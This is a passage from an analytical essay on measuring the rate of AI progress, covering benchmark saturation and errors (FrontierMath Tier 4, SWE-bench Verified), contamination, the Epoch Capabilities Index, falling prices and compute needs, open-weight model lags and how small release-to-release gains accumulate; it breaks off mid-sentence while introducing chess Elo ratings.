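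Private test questions made no measurable difference, although only eight of the benchmarks had them. Multiple-choice tests did no worse than open-ended ones. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of a similar age.

A benchmark that saturates within two years covers only a short part of a trend line. An Epoch AI researcher said on the organization's podcast that most benchmarks now last only months, and very good ones a year or two. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years, partly because experts checked one another's questions. The usual way to build a benchmark was to write text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer in several hours. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described that approach as obsolete.

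How quickly a benchmark saturates depends on how far beyond current models its designers aimed, as well as on how fast AI is improving. New tests could therefore saturate sooner even if AI progress were not speeding up. A benchmark that is saturated on the day it comes out can still be informative, because it shows that AI can already do that kind of task.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated unusually quickly. Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist days. The best model at the time scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra then solved the one problem no AI had yet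 solved, and that Epoch declared the benchmark saturated.

| Date | Model | Problem set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | Original | about 5% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
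| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The line climbs, jumps by 50 points and then flattens, much like the S-curve, but Epoch AI changed the problems just before the jump. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed another seven, leaving 43. So 38 percent of the original problems had been faulty.

If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the original set was about 62 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent would then be about 61 percent of the sound problems, and Fable 5's gain over it would be about 27 points instead of 50. These figures are rough, because models may have got credit for some faulty problems. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all scores rose on the corrected set while the rankings stayed similar, which is consistent with the errors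 having lowered every model's score.

The clean comparison is between models scored on the same set of problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent on the corrected set, so the corrections don't explain any of Fable 5's 13-point lead.

The errors also misled people about how much AI had left to solve. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of FrontierMath's problems. It assumed an error rate of 10 percent to be cautious and concluded, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, that another 20 percent of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the day. The true error rate across all tiers turned out to be 42 percent, so many of the problems that looked too hard probably contained errors.

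Changes in how Epoch ran the test also affected the trend. In November 2025, Epoch raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out. It then reran only a selection of recent, strong models, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so a jump at that point could come from better models or from the bigger budget. Technical failures can also lower a score. When Grok 4 scored 2 percent in July 2025, connection errors had affected eight of the 48 scored problems, and Epoch generally marked those wrong.

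With so few problems, each one is worth about two percentage points. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that counting every problem it solved at least once raises its score from 13 percent to 17. A rise of that size on a chart is weak evidence of progress. The rise from 5 percent to 97.6 percent is far too large to be explained by these sources of error, but the shape of the line between those scores is unreliable.

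### Faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, had a similar problem. The best score had reached 80.9 percent by the end of 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

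That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or about 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84 percent, so by the end of 2025 the best models were close to a ceiling created by the tests. If scores had stalled there, people could easily have mistaken a limit in the tests for a limit in the models.

OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This is called contamination, and it raises scores instead of lowering them, because a model may have memorized an answer that it couldn't have worked out. A model that has memorized the official fix can even pass a faulty test that rejects every other correct fix.

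Contamination distorts the measured rate of progress only if it affects some models more than others. If it added five points to every score, the trend line would be too high but its slope would be right. Newer models, however, have usually trained on more recent text, which is more likely to include published problems and their solutions. That tends to make progress look faster than it is.

FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original scored set, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it couldn't. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 42 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.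 Epoch's check found no sign that access inflated the Tier 4 score, but with so few problems it could easily miss a modest effect, and it doesn't cover later models such as Astra.

Testers can avoid contamination by using tasks that didn't exist when the model was trained. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have benefited from exposure to those vulnerabilities, so it built another version from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. But new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, so if a model does worse on them, we can't tell from the score alone whether it had memorized the old answers or the new test is harder.

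Unsolved problems are safer still, because models can't have memorized the answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked models to prove or disprove 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent, but scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 at about the same time. Both benchmarks consist of very hard mathematics problems, so AI can appear to have almost mastered such problems or barely begun to solve them, depending on which score is used.

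This benchmark will become vulnerable to contamination too, once people or AI systems publish solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* proposes dropping any problem solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. That keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining problems will tend to be the harder ones, so a model's percentage can fall even though its ability hasn't changed.

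## What units can replace benchmark scores?

Students' marks on two different exams aren't directly comparable, because one exam may be much harder than the other. But if enough other students sat both exams, their marks show how much harder it was. Item response theory is a set of statistical methods from educational testing for making this adjustment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts these methods to measure how fast AI models are improving.

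### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues gave every model a single number for its capability, C. Every benchmark got two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The score they expect a model to get is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C−D))).

This is the S-curve from the made-up example of steady progress, with a slope added. The slope depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from solving few of them to solving most, so the slope is steep. If p is the score, the formula can also be written as

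ln(p/(1−p)) = α(C−D).

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

Suppose models A and B both take an easy benchmark and a hard one, and we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The scores then determine the other numbers. The values of ln(p/(1−p)) are in brackets.

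| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% (1) | 12% (−2) |
| Model B | 88% (2) | 50% (0) |

On the easy benchmark, the bracketed number is the model's capability, so A has a capability of 1 and B has a capability of 2. On the hard benchmark, α(1−D) must equal −2 for A, and α(2−D) must equal 0 for B. B's equation gives D = 2, and substituting that into A's equation gives α = 2.

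Suppose an older model took only the easy benchmark and scored 50 percent, while a newer one took only the hard benchmark and scored 88 percent. The older model's capability is 0. The newer model's must satisfy 2(C−2) = 2, so it is 3. The two models have no test in common, but we can still tell they are three units apart because A and B took both tests.

Four scores are just enough to determine four unknowns, so none are left to check whether the S-curve was a good assumption. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about five scores for every unknown, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. No set of values fits that many scores exactly, so they used a computer to search for the values that came closest. On average, the fitted curves accounted for 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81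 percent on those with more than 40.

Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability without using its release date. When they plotted the frontier models' capability against release date, the points still rose in roughly a straight line, with a slope of 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

That is about the distance between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. OpenAI released those two models less than six months apart, but this doesn't mean the company made a year's progress in that time. GPT-4.5 wasn't a frontier model on this scale, since o1, released two months earlier, was already at 2.28.

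### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses the same formula on a more convenient scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' results, so one of their units equals about 24 ECI points. Their trend of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 ECI points a year, with an interval from 11 to 16. The conversion is approximate because the index now draws on newer data, but the result is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since the first reasoning models.

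Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the frontier at 162.5, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Extending Epoch's trend line to mid-November gives about 168. By then two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, were level at the top, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

A score of 162.5 means nothing by itself, but one way to interpret it is to translate it back into benchmark results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* does this for two benchmarks that are equally difficult but have different slopes, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles).

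| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

At 14 points a year, the frontier would take two and a half years to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 11 months on ARC-AGI.

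Epoch AI intends a gain of 10 ECI points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which has no maximum. But the scale's zero is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, so a doubling time for the ECI would be meaningless.

The same models can show linear progress on the ECI and exponential progress on another measure. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about 5 points went with a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would double the time horizon about every four months.

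It is harder to say whether ECI points are equally spaced. If someone stretched the scale so that the step from 150 to 160 was twice as long as the step from 140 to 150, and redrew every benchmark's curve to match, the predicted scores would be exactly the same. The ECI uses the spacing that lets a single simple S-curve describe all the benchmarks reasonably well. That is a good reason to use it, but it can't show that a 10-point gain at the top takes as much extra ability as a 10-point gain lower down. Claims that the ECI is rising in a straight line, or bending, depend on this choice of spacing.

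### What a single number leaves out

Describing a model by one number works only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. That is roughly true of current models, with some exceptions. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well models identify where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch had earlier found that a second number explained much of the remaining variation. He called it "Claudiness", meaning a tendency to be good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

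Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with an overall score of 155 might score 160 for mathematics, meaning it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 160. A very specialised model can have a low ECI and still be excellent at its speciality.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. Ho and colleagues thought their collection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. They used one average score per benchmark instead of the results on individual questions. They pointed out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering each separately would therefore give its questions twice the weight, even though the models had not changed.

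The choice of tests in an index can change a model's score and how large an improvement it appears to be over its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported on 1 September that Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 66 on its Intelligence Index, a rival index, the highest score so far. Eight days later, after a revision of the index, its score was 53. The gaps between models changed too. On the older version, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9, according to results reported with OpenAI's launch of Astra. On the revised version, Artificial Analysis put Astra six points ahead of Sol.

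The ECI handles new tests better, because Epoch estimates their difficulty and keeps the index's two reference models fixed, but its scores still change. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported ECI scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the September data, they had 162.5 and 161.7. The models were the same, but Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so new results for one model can change the estimates for a benchmark and therefore for every other model that took it. A shift of 1.5 points equals more than five weeks of frontier progress. Anyone who compared Fable 5's June score with a newer model's September score would count that shift as an improvement in AI.

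Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks. When most models score close to zero on a test, their results give little information about how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues suspected that their method made such tests look harder than they were. The opposite problem arises when every benchmark in the collection has saturated. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* complained that Epoch had left out models from before 2023. Including them and the older tests they took would have shown whether the scale still works when one generation of benchmarks replaces another.

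In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the curves. The new Bayesian method finds a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, instead of a single best value, and the published ECI is the average of that range. The method also allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others. Epoch AI now requires a model to have at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, the range where a benchmark is most informative.

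The two reference models have no margin of error, because Epoch fixes their scores by definition. The margins widen for models whose scores are further from those two. In the September data, the 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, and for GPT-4 from 120.8 to 130.1. For LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023 with a score of 96, it was almost 18 points wide. Such wide margins make it hard to say exactly how fast AI was improving in 2023, and so how much faster it is improving now.

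Better statistics can't capture what the benchmarks don't measure. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, neither of the two models that topped the index in November met Epoch's standard for an employee when its staff tried them on real tasks.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Prices are on a ratio scale, so we can use them to measure the rate of progress without deciding how far apart two levels of capability are. To do this, we choose a level that some model has already reached and track the lowest price at which anyone can buy it.

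The best-known example comes from Stanford University's AI Index. In November 2022, using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024, 23 months later, it cost $0.07. That is a fall by a factor of 286, and the yearly factor is

(20/0.07)^(12/23) ≈ 19.

Other researchers have got very different answers:

| What they measured | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
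| Price per token, GPT-3.5 level, 2022 to 2024 | 19× | 2.8 months |
| Price per token, GPT-4 level on PhD-level science questions (Epoch AI) | 40× | 2.3 months |
| Price per token, slowest and fastest of Epoch AI's milestones | 9× to 900× | 3.8 to 1.2 months |
| Price of running a benchmark at a given score (*The Price of Progress*) | 5× to 10× | 5.2 to 3.6 months |

The last row comes from work by MIT researchers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) combines data from Epoch and Artificial Analysis to calculate the cost of running whole benchmarks on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. That cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens a model uses, and newer models often use many more because they reason at length before answering. If the price per token falls 40-fold in a year but the model that reaches the chosen level uses five times as many tokens,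 the price per answer falls only eightfold. Such differences could account for much of the gap between the estimates. The price per answer is the better measure of what AI costs to use.

The choice of milestone matters almost as much. Epoch AI studied the price of matching leading models' performance on six benchmarks over three years, and found that it had fallen 100 times faster for some milestones than for others. Some of the most extreme rates may come from short periods. A price that falls 5.5-fold in three months is falling at a rate of 900-fold a year, but it may not continue to fall that fast for another nine months. Epoch noted that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

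Extrapolating a short-term price drop to a yearly rate can give absurd results. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score on its index at $3.26 per task instead of $7.63. It had published its results for Fable 5.1 eight days earlier. If the cost fell 2.3-fold every eight days, it would fall by a factor of tens of quadrillions in a year.

Prices also depend on things other than technology. A company can cut its price to win customers without improving anything, and the MIT paper lists such economic forces among the causes of the fall. Better chips account for part of the rest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but Epoch AI estimates that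 it performs roughly 200 times as well. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, which is also a gain of about 49 percent a year over nine years.

Chips account for only a small part of the fall, because dividing the MIT estimate of 5 to 10 by 1.49 leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year for better models, better software and lower profit margins together.

The best AI can become more expensive to use while everything behind it gets cheaper. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had made a 75 percent cut to its charge for text the model had already processed. At its highest setting, Astra cost about 60 percent more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Price of Progress* warns that benchmark records look less impressive once one counts what they cost.

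The rate at which prices fall measures how quickly an existing capability becomes affordable. Prices could in principle keep falling for years after the most capable models had stopped improving.

### How much less computing it takes

The amount of computation used to train a model is different from the price of using it. Better algorithms and data let a developer train an equally capable model with less computation. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress, and their estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

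The difficulty is that developers improve their methods and increase their computing power at the same time. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues assumed that capability depends on the training compute F, the total number of calculations in training, in this way:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures how good the training methods are. They first estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within such a family, b stays the same, so any difference in capability should come from compute. They then used k to calculate b for every model and see how quickly b rose.

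Three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. To keep capability the same when b rises by 0.297, ln F must fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of about 6 (e^1.77) each year.

This result depends heavily on k, because k sits in the denominator of an exponent. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 gives a factor of 4.5 and a k of 0.12 gives 12. A smaller k also makes b rise faster, because extra compute then explains less of the improvement and better methods must explain more. Using each Llama family alone gave these results:

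| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, but found no good reason to leave it out. They also tried estimating k from every model whose training compute they knew. That gave a fall of only 2.7-fold a year, but this estimate is biased because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so some of the improvement from methods is attributed to compute. The main estimate rose from 6 to 9 when they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

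Most of the published range therefore appears within this one paper, from the same models and much the same data. A sixfold reduction a year is a reasonable central guess, but I wouldn't be surprised

 if the true figure were half or twice as large.

There may not even be a single rate. The formula assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If a new method helps large models more than small ones, it changes k as well as b, and the rate depends on the size of the model. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this assumption. They also counted only the calculations in the final training run, not those used to generate training data with other models.

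The central estimates give a rough idea of where progress comes from. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With k at 0.168, that adds about 0.27 units of capability a year (0.168 × ln 5). Better methods add about 0.30, for a total close to the measured trend of 0.55. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, progress would continue at about half its present speed. But Ho and colleagues' range for progress at fixed compute is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

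Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as another way to track progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Base models have been through pre-training but not post-training, so this measure would miss most of what reasoning models have gained from learning to work through problems.

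### Months behind the frontier

Time can serve as the unit. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. The best of these open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones. We can measure the gap in time by taking an open model's score and looking up how much earlier a frontier model first reached it.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In Epoch AI's September data it has an ECI of 157.3. The first model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. The same calculation for some other open-weight models gives:

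| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

A lag in months requires only a ranking of models, so it avoids the objection that ECI points may not be equally spaced. Stretching or squeezing the ECI scale would change the scores but not the dates on which one model overtook another.

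The lags are still imprecise. Kimi K3's 90 percent interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to lags of about seven and three months. The frontier also advances in jumps, so a small difference in score can mean a large difference in lag. Kimi K2.6 came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored less than two points higher, but by this method it was only five months behind.

DeepSeek said that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The ECI suggests a lag of more than eight months, though V4 Pro's score is uncertain enough that the lag could be just over five months. The index may also understate the lag of open models, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers work harder to raise benchmark scores in particular.

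Published lags often compare different things. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the United States about seven months ahead of China in April 2026, and attributed the lead to having about ten times as much computing power. This lag compares countries, and some Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Those models have to be small as well as open, so they are probably further behind than Kimi K3. The gaps between companies at the frontier are shorter still. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress at the trend rate.

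To work out how fast the frontier is moving, we need the gap in points as well as the lag, because a follower can stay four months behind a slow leader or a fast one. When Kimi K3 came out, the frontier stood at 162.5, about 5 points above it. The frontier had gained those points in a little over four months, which again works out at about 14 points a year. If the frontier had been moving at the 6 points a year of the non-reasoning models, the same lag would have meant a gap of only about 2 points.

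## Can many small steps add up to rapid progress?

The frontier has gained about 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, even though most of the models that took the lead were only slightly better than the one they replaced. The rate of progress is the size of an improvement divided by the time it took, so a series of small, frequent improvements can add up to rapid progress without any single release looking like a leap. People who follow AI closely tend to miss this because they compare each new model with the last and conclude from the small difference that progress is slow.

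A child who grows six centimetres a year grows about a millimetre a week. Parents who measure the child every week will mostly pick up differences in posture and socks, and in some weeks the child will seem to have shrunk. A grandparent who visits once a year will see the growth immediately.

The comparison to children's growth makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is, because everyone already knows that children keep growing for years. For AI, someone has to show that the small steps are real improvements rather than measurement errors, and that they aren't shrinking too quickly to add up to much.

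### The records since GPT-4

Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 lists record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. Combining the two lists gives 17 models since GPT-4 that scored higher than every model before them.

| Model | Released | ECI | Gain on previous record | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 352 |
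| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 38 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
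| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |

The median gain is about 2 points, and the total is 36.3. Epoch AI compares an 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the total is more than four times as large.

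The steps since GPT-4 weren't all small. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, together account for 12.7 points, more than a third of the total. But the other 15 steps averaged 1.6 points each and still added up to nearly 24.

A step of 2 points is hard to tell apart from measurement error, since the 90 percent interval for one of these models is typically about 5 points wide. Excluding the index's two reference models, which have no interval, 15 models set records after GPT-4, and for ten of them the interval includes the previous record. This is only a rough test because the models were scored on many of the same benchmarks. Some errors probably push neighbouring scores up or down together, so the difference between two neighbours may be more certain than their separate intervals suggest.

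A single step can turn from a gain into a loss when Epoch AI updates its estimates. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had set a new record, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. A later Epoch AI analysis put Fable 5 behind by 0.3 points, but by September it was ahead again, by 0.8. That step is a poor basis for any conclusion about the speed of AI progress.

The total is much more certain than the steps, because most of the errors cancel. Write each measured score as the true capability c plus an error e. Adding up all the steps from model 0 to model n gives

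(cₙ − c₀) + (eₙ − e₀).

When the steps are added together, the errors in the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only those in the first and last scores. If o3's score is 2 points too high, the step up to o3 is 2 points too large, but the step from o3 to o3-pro is 2 points too small. The total therefore includes the progress from all 17 steps but no more error than a single step. The top of GPT-4's 90 percent interval is 29 points below the bottom of Fable 5's.

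A sceptic could object that a list of records can only go up. That is true, and lucky errors would produce some new records even if AI had stopped improving. Suppose that Epoch had tested 168 equally capable models, the number its index covered in the later analysis. The second model would have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, the third a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of record-holders is

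1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/168 ≈ 5.7,

which includes the first model. With random errors as large as Epoch's intervals imply, the highest score would be only about 4 points above the models' true level. Luck could therefore explain several records and a few points, but nothing like 36. This calculation covers random errors only. If developers have become better at raising benchmark scores without making their models more useful, that would inflate the total, and taking more measurements wouldn't help.

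### How often companies release models

The size of a typical step depends on how often models come out as well as on how fast they are improving:

step size = yearly rate × years between steps.

At 14 points a year, models released seven weeks apart should differ by 14 × 7/52, or about 1.9 points. That is close to the median step in the table, where the median wait between models is also seven weeks.

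| Time between models | Step at 14 points a year |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 28 points |
| 1 year | 14 points |
| 6 months | 7 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 points |
| 7 weeks | 1.9 points |
| 1 month | 1.2 points |
| 1 week | 0.3 points |

Frequent releases make each advance look smaller without slowing progress. People who try every new model will be unimpressed almost every time, while someone who last used a chatbot two years ago may be astonished. Unless they keep records, the people who follow AI most closely are therefore in the worst position to notice how fast it is improving.

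GPT-5, which disappointed many people in August 2025, is a good example. It scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, but that gain came in ten steps, the last of which was GPT-5's 2.5-point gain over o3-pro. Anyone comparing GPT-5 with the previous record saw only that last step. If nobody had released anything between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the whole 24 points would have arrived on one day.

But judging release by release doesn't always understate the speed. Claude 3 Opus came out 352 days after GPT-4 and scored only 0.3 points higher. By the time Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared, 15 months after GPT-4, four models had set new records and the frontier had gained about 4 points, or 3 a year. Those small steps mostly reflected slow progress, at least on this index. GPT-4's score is uncertain enough that the true rate could have been anything from roughly zero to 7 points a year, but even 7 is only half the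 later rate.

How long a model stays on top is a poor measure of speed too. Epoch AI found that the longest lead since GPT-4's was o1's, at 98 days, and that the median was about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that today's top models "barely survive seven weeks at the top". More competitors could make leads this short without any faster progress. Suppose that one company releases a model every year and gains 14 points each time, so each model leads for a year. If six competitors then reach the same trend line and the seven companies space their releases evenly, each model leads for about seven weeks, but the frontier still gains 14 points a year.

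Leads are also short partly because Epoch counts any increase, however small, as taking the lead. Epoch says several leads would be somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

### Zeno's breakthrough

Small steps don't always add up to much. In a counterexample called Zeno's breakthrough, each discovery in a field is half as big as the one before. The first takes one unit of time, the second takes another half a unit, the third another third of a unit, and so on.

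| Breakthrough | Wait since the last one | Size of advance | Rate of advance during the wait | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 0.31 | 1.938 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 0.19 | 1.969 |

The rate of advance in this field falls after the second breakthrough, and the total advance never passes 2. But the number of breakthroughs grows almost exponentially, doubling about every 0.7 units of time, with 82 by time 5 and more than 12,000 by time 10. The waits between them add up without limit, so the field goes on forever. Anyone who judged the field by counting breakthroughs would wrongly think that progress was accelerating.

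Ruling out an advance of 1/32 as too small to be a breakthrough requires a cut-off, and the number of breakthroughs would depend on where people set it. The field fades gradually whatever they choose, but if they counted only advances of at least 1/16, they would see five breakthroughs at shorter and shorter intervals and then none ever again. If they lowered the cut-off each time the advances got smaller, they would see an endless boom.

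Halving is an extreme case, and a slower decline is harder to spot. Suppose each advance is 99 percent as big as the last, and the waits between advances shrink as they did in the halving example. The rate of advance rises to 37 times its starting value over the first 99 breakthroughs and then falls, and total progress never exceeds 100 times the size of the first advance. At the peak, the rate has risen throughout the field's history, but the field has already made 63 percent of the progress it will ever make.

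Shrinking steps don't by themselves show a slowdown, however. If the waits stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the advances follow the same sequence, each advance is smaller than the last but takes proportionally less time. The rate therefore stays at 1, and the total grows without limit. Small steps can add up to a lot if they don't shrink too fast, and progress slows only if they shrink faster than the waits between them.

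The ECI records since o1-mini look more like this steady case than like Zeno's breakthrough. The average step shrank slightly, from 2.3 points for the first six steps after o1-mini to 2.0 for the next six. The average wait between steps also fell, from 65 days to 55, if the second figure includes the days from Fable 5's release to 1 September. The frontier gained about 13 points a year in the first period and 13.5 in the second.

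Twelve steps are too few to rule out a gradual decline. If each step were 99 percent the size of the one before, the twelfth would be only about 10 percent smaller than the first. Nobody could detect a decline that small among steps that range from 0.3 to 6 points.

### How steady gains can have sudden effects

The steps described so far are gains in capability. Their effects can be much more abrupt, and chess is a well-documented example.

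Chess players and chess programs have Elo ratings, which rise when they do better than expected and fall when they do worse. If a program's rating is d points higher than its opponent's, its expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

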